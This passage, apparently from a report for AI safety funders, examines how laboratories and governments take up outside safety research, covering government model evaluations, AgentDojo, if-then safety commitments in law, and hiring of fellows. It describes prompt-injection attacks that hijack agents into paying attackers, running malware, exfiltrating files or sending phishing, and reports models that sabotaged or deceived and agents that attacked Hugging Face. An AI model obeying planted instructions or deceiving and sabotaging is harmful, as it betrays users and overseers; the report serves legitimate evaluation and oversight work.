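Laboratories have reasons to adopt research that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. Inoculation prompting, for example, requires only a line of text, and Wichers and colleagues presented it as an alternative to better oversight, which can be expensive. It also reduces cheating on code, a fault that annoys paying customers. Outside reviewers can improve a company's reputation even if it ignores them. OpenAI gave building trust as one of its aims in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). If laboratories adopt mainly what is cheap or good for business, a funder who looks at uptake will see which research is commercially attractive and may miss the most useful safety research.

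The reply is that a method can serve the business and still prevent harm. Laboratories are more likely to keep a cheap method when facing a deadline, and competitors can easily copy it. Users and the public benefit from a model that doesn't cheat or deceive. A funder has no reason to regret that a laboratory profits from a grantee's work if the work also reduces risk. This argument is persuasive, but the funder still has to show that the risk fell.

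A laboratory can help show this by training two copies of a model, one with inoculation prompting and one without, and comparing them on cheating, which customers notice, and on sabotage or deception, which they might not. Anthropic's experiment of November 2025 came close to this. The inoculated model cheated as before, so customers would have gained little, but it sabotaged and deceived much less, which suggests the benefit was mainly to safety. Wichers and colleagues, by contrast, mostly measured faults that a product team would want to fix anyway.

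Cost is a second kind of evidence, because a company that wants only a better product or reputation should stop when safety becomes expensive. OpenAI reported after the incident that its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also scrapped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Even that decision is ambiguous evidence. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman presented it as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. Lawsuits and political pressure can also make expensive precautions worth paying for, so cost is better evidence of how seriously a company takes a safeguard than of its motives.

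The most telling evidence on outside reviewers would be whether OpenAI published an unfavourable finding that it had a commercial reason to ignore, and whether it delayed a model that was otherwise ready to sell. Transluce may be able to find this out in a second assessment, which it and OpenAI intend to conduct over about eight weeks in early 2027. That assessment would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

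## Use in government testing, standards and law

Funders highly value government use of the research they fund because a law can change how every frontier laboratory behaves at once. This use is hard to trace because statutes have no reference lists and officials seldom explain where a clause came from. Government testing is the easier place to start, since testers usually name at least some of the tests they run.

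### Outside work in government evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until mid-2025) are public bodies that publish detailed evaluations of AI models. CAISI sometimes adds an appendix that describes each test and names who built it. The appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone can download, describes 12 tests in current use. CAISI developed eight of them, OpenAI two, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon and New York University one each.

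The appendix doesn't cover funding, but the two university tests are the obvious ones to check for a grant, as with tests named in a system card. The in-house tests may also draw on outside work. One uses hacking problems from a platform at Arizona State University, and three use problems from student mathematics competitions. Retired tests can matter too, as CAISI still includes old Cybench scores in its charts of progress over time.

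Two evaluations can rely on the same test to very different degrees. Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. CAISI combined ExploitBench with other hacking tests to rate GLM-5.2. A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which based the model's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They also ran the model through a simulated company network, and it scored well below the best American models on both tests. A funder of ExploitBench could fairly claim that two governments relied on it for that finding.

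Four of the eight tests that CAISI built are private. This prevents developers from training on the answers, but outsiders cannot check whether the tests borrow ideas from other work. Outside groups can also supply tests with hidden answers. In May 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning.

Sometimes the government is both the funder and the user. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, thanked UK AISI as the main sponsor and a judge of a contest with $171,800 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also helped pay for it. If any of these sponsors used the results, that would be weaker evidence than use by an outsider.

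### AgentDojo, from Zurich to Washington

AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but an attacker has planted text telling it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo then checks the simulated bank's records to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. Some earlier benchmarks used a second language model to judge the result, but an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

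The banking part has 16 user tasks and nine attacks, which makes 144 pairs. Three other simulated settings (an office, a workplace chat service and a travel agency) bring the total to 629.

Debenedetti, Zhang and four colleagues published the *AgentDojo* test in June 2024. All six worked at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and three also worked at the company Invariant Labs. According to the paper's acknowledgements, armasuisse Science and Technology, part of Switzerland's defence procurement agency, supported Debenedetti, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded Zhang. They don't mention funding for the other four. Neither funder specialises in AI safety, so a safety foundation that counted AgentDojo among the field's successes would need other evidence that its own money had helped.

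The American institute used AgentDojo in January 2025 to test agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its staff spent several days fixing bugs and extending the software. They added attacks that made the agent run a malicious program, send out all the user's files, or write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. They then released their version for others to use.

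The testers also worked with UK AISI to write new attacks aimed at this model. In the simulated office, the strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

This is better evidence of uptake than a score in a system card, because the staff thought AgentDojo was worth repairing and improving. But it was still a trial, and the results came too late to affect the model's release, since Anthropic had released it about three months earlier.

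The evidence after January 2025 is uneven. UK AISI's public library of tests has a page on *AgentDojo* that gives instructions for running the test and credits the American extensions. Being listed there makes a test easy to run, but doesn't show that UK AISI has used it to evaluate a new model.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence. It describes joint testing by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, France, Kenya and elsewhere. One part tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and 13 of its 158 tasks (about 8%) came from AgentDojo. Singapore led this part, mainly to learn how to test agents in several languages; the scores were secondary. The paper lists AgentDojo as "contributed by France AISI", meaning that the French institute brought it to the exercise but did not build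 it.

In September 2025 CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware, much like the attacks the institute had added to AgentDojo. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, doesn't name the test, so the resemblance is only a reason to look further.

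By July 2026 CAISI was using a private test called HijackEval. Like AgentDojo, it simulates an office with email, a calendar and documents, but CAISI's description of it doesn't mention AgentDojo. CAISI may have built it from its improved copy of AgentDojo or started again. CAISI still tailors attacks to each model, as Debenedetti and colleagues had recommended, but security researchers were doing this long before AgentDojo. CAISI also has a newer source of attacks, a Gray Swan contest whose data it will use to improve its measurements. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in the contest, and that every model failed at least once. If AgentDojo still influences CAISI's measurements, its influence is becoming hard to separate from that of other sources.

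In April 2025 AgentDojo won $50,000 in a competition for safety benchmarks, as Invariant Labs announced in *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). The non-profit Center for AI Safety ran the competition with sponsorship from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The American institute had used AgentDojo three months before the prize, so winning it can't explain that use. The competition might still claim some credit, since it had been running for about a year and the hope of winning might have encouraged the researchers earlier, though only they could say whether it did.

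### If-then commitments, from proposal to law

Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies with the new rules in Europe and California, and credits METR itself with introducing the concept in 2023. The table traces the idea from that point.

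| Date | Text | Wording or content that carries the idea | Evidence of a link to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Pause if safeguards fall behind a model's capabilities | METR's account of its own role |
| May 2024 | Company commitments at the AI summit in Seoul | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them | Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed, already had such policies |
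| February 2025 | Meta's framework | If nothing can reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development" | Meta had promised a framework at Seoul |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | "systemic risk tiers" that are "defined in terms of model capabilities" | The EU's AI Act told drafters to consider international approaches |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | "thresholds" for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | The bill's author credited a report by a state expert group |
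| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, much as in California | The governor said that the law built on California's |

The best-documented link is between the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit and companies' safety frameworks. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, four more joined later, and METR counted 12 that had published one by December 2025. But some frameworks existed before the summit, so the promise can't have prompted them.

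The links to the laws are weaker, and nothing in the table connects METR directly to SB 53. Its work could have reached California lawmakers through the company frameworks, the state's expert group or the groups that lobbied for the bill. Lawmakers might also have thought of thresholds without it, since regulators have used them in other industries for decades. METR's donors can reasonably claim that it contributed to an idea that later became law. To claim credit for the law itself, they would have to show that California would have written a different law without METR's work.

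Government rules have adopted the thresholds more fully than the duty to stop. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 company frameworks, and for halting deployment in nine. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but does not generally require them to stop if their safeguards prove inadequate. New York's legislature first passed a version that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. The EU Code is stricter because companies that sign it may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, although they write the criteria themselves.

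Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy, weakened it in February 2026 by dropping its strictest part, a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A form of the idea had become law in California the month before, when SB 53 came into force. The law requires a company to follow its own framework and to publish and justify any important change, but it doesn't forbid such changes.

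Companies can also go further than the law requires. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, although SB 53 did not require a pause. A funder should therefore record when each company adopted a commitment, when it changed the terms, and whether it ever acted on them. A funder that stops tracking companies once a bill passes will miss most of this information.

### Finding the source of a clause

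Four tools help with this kind of search, and each covers a different part of the process.

The quickest way to find government uses of research is to search a database such as Overton, which matches references in government and think tank publications to research papers. The search can reveal that a grantee's work was cited in an official report from a country the funder hadn't thought to check. But it will miss research that influenced a statute without being cited in it, and it may count a think tank's citations of its own earlier work. As with academic citations, the tracer still has to read each one in context.

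Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so a tracer can compare them to find when a clause first appeared, then look for what happened just before. California's SB 53 had no requirement for safety frameworks when it was introduced in January 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, its author, added one in July, a few weeks after the state's expert group published its final report. The timing supports his statement that he drew on the report.

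Software can also search for phrases that two texts share. This works well for laws copied from one another, but can miss ideas that drafters have reworded. The EU Code's "systemic risk tiers" and SB 53's "multiple-tiered thresholds" express much the same idea with little wording in common. Shared wording is stronger evidence of a common source when the words are unusual, because two drafters could easily write "catastrophic risk" without having read the same paper.

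Records of hearings and consultations show who tried to influence a text. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which often means helping to draft it. One of SB 53's sponsors was Encode AI, whose financial supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This connects the fund to the law much more directly than a citation would. Consultations are open to more people, so taking part in one is weaker evidence of influence. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes a comment on the security of AI agents, sent to the US standards agency NIST, of which CAISI is part. Apollo recommended faster progress in the science of detecting scheming. To find out whether NIST took this advice, a tracer would have to compare the agency's later guidance with what it had planned before the consultation.

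Interviews with legislative staff can fill in what the documents leave out, including which drafts staff read and whom they called. Interviewers should first ask where a clause came from without naming the grantee, because staff who hear the name first may agree out of politeness that the work was useful. Staff may forget details or prefer to credit the politician they work for. Asking two people separately and comparing their answers with dated drafts helps. Officials also receive private advice that they will not discuss.

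### What dates can rule out

A paper can't have caused a policy text that was written before the paper came out, though it may have helped people justify that text. Comparing dates therefore rules out many claims of influence before anyone has to conduct an interview. For a law, the relevant date is when the disputed wording first appeared in a draft, which can be months before a governor signs it.

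*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent auditors should check AI companies' safety claims. It defined four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper came too late to influence SB 53 or the EU Code, but it could influence later laws, and its vocabulary would make that easy to notice. If a bill required an audit at "AI Assurance Level 2", the drafters would almost certainly have taken the term from the paper or from someone who had read it.

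The test also has to use the right version of a document. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison quotes SB 53, so it came after the law. But METR published the first edition in August 2024, before both SB 53 and the EU Code, and it could have reached the drafters of either.

A grant can fail the test even when the research passes, as the AI Safety Fund's grant to SecureBio did. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants by the charity, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. One was $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which had already built a standard format for reporting test results. CAISI has adopted the format, but the grant pays for a public dashboard. Another was $500,000 to FAR.AI, whose earlier work showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built tests for manipulation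 and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. The new money is for tests that FAR.AI is developing for the EU's AI Office. CAISI's adoption of the format and Google's changes to Gemini are good evidence that the grantees do useful work, and good reasons to fund them, but they did not result from these grants.

Publication dates can also mislead, because researchers share drafts and talk to companies long before they publish. Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR, then still part of the Alignment Research Center, published its own explanation of the idea. METR's proposal could still have led to the policy. A dated draft, or an acknowledgement by Anthropic, would be better evidence of the order of events than the publication dates.

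### Counting meetings

Some advocates of AI legislation want funders to measure policy work by its activity. They suggest counting meetings with politicians, events politicians attend, favourable mentions in the mainstream press, endorsements in congressional press releases, and edits to bills, weighted by importance. For work with agencies and courts, a funder could count edits to regulations and citations of legal briefs in judges' opinions.

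They reason that policy work lacks the measures that other charities routinely use. A malaria programme counts malaria cases, so its staff will probably notice if the bed nets are working. A funder that waits for a visible fall in AI risk may wrongly conclude that advocacy achieves nothing. Counts also let the funder spot a group that has done very little.

However, the measures differ greatly in what they can show. A meeting is at best evidence of awareness, while an edit is evidence of use if the group proposed the wording before the draft containing it was written. If one group holds 100 meetings and changes nothing, while another holds four with the staff writing a bill and gets one clause changed, a count of meetings scores the first group 25 times higher. Such a count would also encourage pointless meetings, as grantmakers expect scoring sheets to do.

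An edit to a bill may never become law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter AI safety bill, in 2024, so a group that had improved one of its clauses would have changed the bill but not the law. Parts of the bill's approach returned in SB 53 a year later, so a funder that dismissed the group's work after the veto would have done so too soon.

Funders can't always verify a grantee's count of its meetings with officials. British ministers and European commissioners publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but American lobbying disclosures cover spending and issues, not individual meetings. A funder could still reasonably use meeting counts to check that a grantee has done what it promised. When reporting to its own donors, the funder should list edits to official texts separately, with the proposed wording and the dates.

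### When critics follow the same links

Critics also trace money from AI safety funders to policy, and some conclude that the funders have too much influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was using a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to fund fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers on speculative catastrophes and on rules that favoured the leading companies. Horizon replied that its programme was not meant to promote particular policies.

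The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made a broader accusation in 2026, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, to win support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI. It cited the funders of Encode AI, which had helped to organise an open letter by 1,300 laboratory employees, and those of Redwood, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR. It also listed the investigators' former employers, accounts on an effective altruism forum, friendships and marriages. The article includes no reply from the people it names.

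Many of the financial links are real, and the funders publish them. The accusation of a plan is much weaker, partly because of the dates. By the Stanford Review's own chronology, two members of Congress introduced bills on 23 July, five days before the open letter and a month before the investigators' report, so neither document can have caused the bills. One of the sponsors cited the attack itself as his reason. The Stanford Review also emphasizes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with a departing Anthropic researcher 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. This shows that he spoke to a reporter before the announcement, but not that a funder arranged the interview.

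A funder who credits a grantee with influencing a law and a critic who blames the grantee for it both need to show that the drafter did something different as a result of meeting the grantee, not just that the two met.

The critics have a better argument about independence. Encode AI and Redwood both receive money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and an official who hears similar advice from both may count it as two separate opinions. Some groups also coordinate deliberately. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, which helps about 130 organisations align their strategies and respond together to events. It also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for polling and press work to defend Britain's position on AI safety. Founders Pledge announced both grants itself, and political campaigns of every kind coordinate this way.

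A chart of acquaintances can't show whether such influence is undue. That depends partly on whether officials knew who was paying for the advice and whether they also heard from people who disagreed. Grantees can address the first concern by naming their main funders whenever they testify or submit a comment. To prove premeditation, The Stanford Review would need messages, drafts or witnesses showing that the people it names agreed on a plan and carried it out.

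## Grantees hired by the laboratories

Laboratories sometimes take up outside research by hiring the person who did it. Researchers know many things that never appear in their papers, such as which experiments failed and which tools to avoid. In a survey by the research fellowship MATS, one former fellow described learning about the field as "an osmosis process and hard to attribute to specific people". A laboratory that hires a researcher also gains this knowledge, and no citation will record it. The job is easy to observe, because it has an employer and a start date and often appears on LinkedIn, so hires appeal to funders who need something to count.

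However, a hire alone meets none of the four grades of adoption, since even the lowest requires laboratory staff to reproduce a result. It also does not show that the laboratory wanted the work the grant funded. For example, Scott Alexander's grantees who later worked at Anthropic had won their grant for drug-trial software.

### Three counts of where fellows went

MATS first surveyed its alumni in 2024, covering the four programmes it ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned), and another 29% did alignment research independently. MATS reported the combined 78% as working on alignment. The survey doesn't show how many joined laboratories. MATS told a reader that people on laboratories' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category,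 which also includes staff of charities and universities.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses the results and puts the share working at AI safety non-profits or companies at 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort. Its table of 106 respondents has a column for frontier laboratories that is almost certainly wrong. The percentages imply that 86 of the 106 worked at a frontier laboratory and 101 at an AI safety organisation, so at least 81 would have to be in both groups. Counting Anthropic as a safety organisation might explain some of the overlap, but the column also places all 18 people from the most recent cohort at a frontier laboratory, when they had barely finished the main programme.

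The answers about what MATS had done for people are more useful. People most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The analysis concludes that connections and résumés matter more than skills, but this is true only if the categories are added together. The difference matters for uptake because better skills change what a new employee can do for a laboratory, while a stronger résumé may only change which of two equally good applicants gets the job.

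For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, instead of using a survey. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay had no formal definition of safety work. He extracted information with AI tools, made a quick, subjective judgement about each person, and warned readers to treat the result as a rough indication. He also estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier laboratories, but this excludes anyone who was explicitly on a safety team. The estimate therefore omits the people a funder would most like to count, and the total share at laboratories remains unknown.

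### Who replies

Suppose 46 of a programme's 100 alumni reply to a survey, and 36 of those 46 work in safety. The programme can truthfully report that 78% of respondents work in safety, but the share of all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 54 do, to 90%, if they all do.

MATS's first survey had these proportions, so the same range applies to it. The true figure is probably below 78%, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer, but we can't tell from the replies how far below. The 2025 survey probably drew replies from a smaller share of alumni. The podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, from The Cognitive Revolution, puts the number of MATS alumni at 446, so 123 replies would be about 28%.

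Looking up the missing people online would help. If the programme in the example found 30 of the missing 54, and 15 of them worked in safety, the range would narrow to between 51% and 75%. But Clay thinks the public profiles he used cover only a third to a half of all alumni of the nine fellowships. If they cover only a third, the true share in safety work could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. The direction of the error is not obvious, because people who have left the field may delete the fellowship from their profiles, but so may senior researchers who are tired of messages from strangers.

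Even with a high response rate, broad employer categories can hide how many grantees the laboratories hired. In its call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS claimed that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organisations it listed. The list includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Redwood, and it ends with "and more", so the figure doesn't show how many of the 200 worked at the laboratories.

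### Two jobs in pretraining

In MATS's first survey, three people who had completed the programme chose the category "working/interning on AI capabilities", meaning work to make AI more powerful. One gave their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", another as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was at a start-up incubator. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text and gains much of its general ability.

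A funder that counted hires by frontier laboratories would record both Anthropic jobs as successes. The survey's headline figures obscure these jobs in a different way. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person in 72. It removed two people who had not completed the programme in the period covered, and two of the remaining three had replied too late to be included in the statistics. Adding those two would give three in 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this figure misleading because it would still exclude other late replies.

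The descriptions are also too short to show what these people did. Someone in pretraining might work full-time on removing instructions for making weapons from the training data, and someone on a safety team might mostly fix faults that annoy customers. Job titles are no clearer. Another alumnus was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean almost any technical job. The alumnus explained in the rest of the answer that the job was on Evan Hubinger's team, working on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault.

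A tracer has to ask which team each person joined and what they have worked on since, and ask again every year or two because people change teams or leave. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has mentioned an alumnus who joined a capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible. Mikita Balesni has left OpenAI. His time there makes it more plausible that his 2024 paper on safety cases influenced the company's training rules, but to attribute that influence to his hiring, a tracer would need to know what he worked on and when.

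### Who would have got there anyway

About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). Many people who can get through a selection like that would do well without the fellowship. MATS's own data support this, because some of the fellows' later success was predictable before they arrived. In *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, MATS's analysts used application data to predict which fellows would later publish. Given one fellow who did and one who didn't, the model ranked the one who published higher 72–78% of the time, and reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the clearest signal. The accuracy is somewhat inflated because the analysts tested the model on the same people they had used to build it.

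Alumni tend to give the programme more credit. In the 2024 survey, only 8% of those asked about their job applications said that MATS had not contributed to their progress. On publications, 78% said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim. People who enjoyed the programme may also overstate its contribution.

The organisers of a 2022 course on AI alignment measured their baseline more carefully. They looked up all 342 people they had admitted, so the count did not depend on who answered a survey. At the start, 18 were working on AI safety, compared with 123 about two years later. Of the additional 105, 85 had already wanted to enter the field. The organisers believed that the course had helped these 85 find useful work sooner, and that most of the other 20 would not have been working in the field without it. A funder that claimed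 all 123 would be counting at least six times as many people as the organisers thought they had brought into the field. Even 20 may be too high, because AI safety grew quickly in those two years and some of these people might have entered it anyway.

### Uptake or loss

Supporters of laboratory hiring point out that some alignment research requires direct access to frontier models. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who admits that his job makes him biased, argues that whoever builds the most powerful AI should have an excellent alignment team. Kidd adds that a stronger pool of applicants probably leads these teams to hire more people in total. On this view, a fellow who joins a laboratory brings skill and ideas to engineers who can apply them to the most capable models, and can keep explaining and adapting a method long after a paper's readers have turned to other work.

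Some defenders accept that a few fellows will work on capabilities but argue that safety still gains, because it starts from a smaller base. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the main danger is that capabilities advance too quickly, the 500 extra capabilities researchers could do harm even as the ratio improved.

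Critics point to the shortage of researchers outside the laboratories. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the three most popular employers in a careers survey of one MATS cohort. In a comment on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, someone who works on AI policy suspected that most fellows would do more good at a government institute, at METR or in a new organisation. Laboratories are popular and pay well, so they can find talented people without a charity's help. The groups that check their work, such as METR and Redwood, are much smaller and lose a lot when one experienced person leaves. Anyone who leaves for a laboratory also becomes less free to criticise it in public.

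Another question is who should pay for the training. Kidd says one benefit of MATS is that senior staff on laboratories' safety teams can work with a fellow for up to six and a half months before hiring them. This also gives the company a long trial period that a charity pays for. Anthropic funds its own fellowship programme, so at least one laboratory evidently thinks such training is worth paying for. The criticism that charities are subsidising laboratories' recruitment is particularly awkward for Coefficient Giving, which has funded MATS and whose main donors have a stake in Anthropic.

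Both descriptions fit some hires. To find out which fits a particular one, a tracer needs four facts.

| Fact to establish | Points to uptake | Points to loss |
|---|---|---|
| What the person works on | A project that continues or applies their earlier safety research | Making models more capable |
| Whether their method is in use | Colleagues run it on internal or released models | Nobody has tried it after two years |
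| Who would otherwise have had the job | Nobody suitable, so the team would have been smaller | An applicant who was just as good |
| Who takes over their old work | A successor starts within weeks | The project stops |

The last two are the hardest to discover, and they can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator leaves a charity for a laboratory's safety team, and the charity loses half a year of work because it takes six months to find a replacement. If the laboratory's second choice would have been 90% as productive, the laboratory gains a tenth of a year's work each year, so it takes five years to make up for the charity's loss. If the second choice would have been half as productive, it takes one year. This calculation treats work in the two places as equally valuable, which the two sides dispute. It also ignores the possibility that the second choice might take the charity's vacancy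 and shorten the gap.

Hiring managers could roughly answer the question about the second choice, and former employers know how long a post stayed empty. A funder could ask both when a grantee moves. Clay's finding that most fellows in safety work are at non-profits suggests that laboratories have not emptied the independent sector. But that finding is only a count of people, and the loss could still be serious if the laboratories hired the most experienced ones. Someone at MATS thought it plausible that between one and five fellows accounted for most of a cohort's impact. If so, where those few went matters more than the share of fellows at each type of employer.

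### Following the applicants who just missed

A better design would compare the people a programme accepted with those it narrowly rejected, and follow both groups for several years. If, hypothetically, 80% of those accepted and 60% of those narrowly rejected were in safety work after three years, the programme's estimated effect would be about 20 percentage points. The same comparison would work for laboratory jobs, work on capabilities and the use of a person's methods.

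MATS has much of what it would need to compare the people it accepted with similar applicants it turned down. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Separate research groups ranked their own applicants, so the fairest comparison is between the last few people a group accepted and the first few it turned down. These people may differ very little. Application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A standardised coding test helped to predict who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. Some applicants may therefore have missed a place for reasons that had little to do with their research ability, which would make them useful for the comparison. The evidence isn't conclusive, because mentors rated only the people who got in, whose test scores may have varied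 less than those of all applicants.

Kidd has said that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. That makes them a better comparison group than the general public or even the average applicant.

One cohort would be too small to show whether the programme had an effect. If 30% of the 120 accepted applicants and 20% of the 63 on the waiting list took safety jobs at laboratories, the difference would be 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +23, so the programme might have had no effect. With four cohorts of the same size and the same results, the interval would be about 4 to 16.

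Repeat applications also complicate the comparison. *10.0 process & design questions* counts 569 people who had applied before, about a quarter of the pool, but the application form didn't ask which earlier cohort they had applied to. Some near misses will get in the next year. Analysts should keep them in the group they started in and report how many there were. This makes the programme's effect look smaller, but removing them would take out many of the most determined people. Near misses may also join another fellowship, since a fifth of the people in Clay's data had attended more than one. The comparison would then show what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is useful to a funder choosing between programmes but less informative about fellowships as a whole.

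The researchers should decide in advance what counts as safety work, and look up both groups in the same way after one, three and five years. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know which applicants had received offers. If a mentor can't choose between two applicants for the last place, drawing lots would be fairer than guessing and make the comparison much stronger.

MATS's published analyses do not use this design, because they cover only the later work of people the programme admitted. Clay's data don't include rejected applicants either. He lists how a fellowship affects people's careers as an open question, has asked for collaborators to work on it, and reports that several fellowship leaders want the answer. Kidd has said he would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team to an internal one. Such a team would need MATS's rankings and waiting lists, which only MATS can provide.

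## How much of an outcome to credit to a grant

MATS could compare accepted fellows with near misses because it has so many applicants. A funder that paid for one paper, and later saw a laboratory adopt the method in it, has only one case to study. It needs to answer three separate questions:

- Did the research cause the laboratory to change?
- Would someone have done the research without the grant?
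- If several funders paid, how much of the credit should each claim?

It is easy to merge these, but research can matter a great deal even when the grant behind it made no difference.

### Testing whether the research caused the change

Historians and political scientists use process tracing to explain single events. They list the possible explanations for an outcome, work out what evidence they would expect to find if each were true, and look for it. The method has four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it. Suppose a charity publishes a technique for detecting deception in a model's reasoning, and a year later a laboratory starts using a similar one.

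- *Straw in the wind.* The charity's staff once gave a talk at the laboratory. This makes influence a little more likely, but laboratories have many visiting speakers.
- *Hoop.* The laboratory's engineers could have read the paper before they designed their method. If they couldn't have, the claim fails. If they could have, it survives but gains little. Comparing the date of a paper with the date of a draft law is a hoop test.
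- *Smoking gun.* The laboratory's code repeats an odd mistake from the charity's code. Copying is by far the likeliest explanation. Finding no such mistake would prove little, because careful engineers rewrite what they borrow.
- *Doubly decisive.* A complete, dated design record lists every source the engineers used. Whether or not the paper is on the list, the record settles the matter. Tracers rarely find one piece of evidence this good, though several weaker pieces can sometimes do the same job together.

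Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on these judgements. Suppose a tracer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the paper shaped the laboratory's method, then finds a citation of the paper in an internal design note. The tracer would expect to find one with probability 0.9 if the paper had shaped the method, and 0.1 if it hadn't, since engineers sometimes cite papers they don't use. In 100 cases like this, the paper would have shaped the method in 30, and 27 of those would have a citation. So would 7 of the other 70. Of the 34 cases with a citation, 27 would therefore be real influence:

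(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If the tracer had searched the note and found no citation, the probability would have fallen to about 0.05.

*Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) gives similar estimates for a claim that one organisation's report shaped another's strategy. The table applies them to the same starting probability of 0.3. The last row is invented.

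| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The first organisation shared confidential drafts | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Hoop | The report and the strategy broadly agree | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | Long passages match | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
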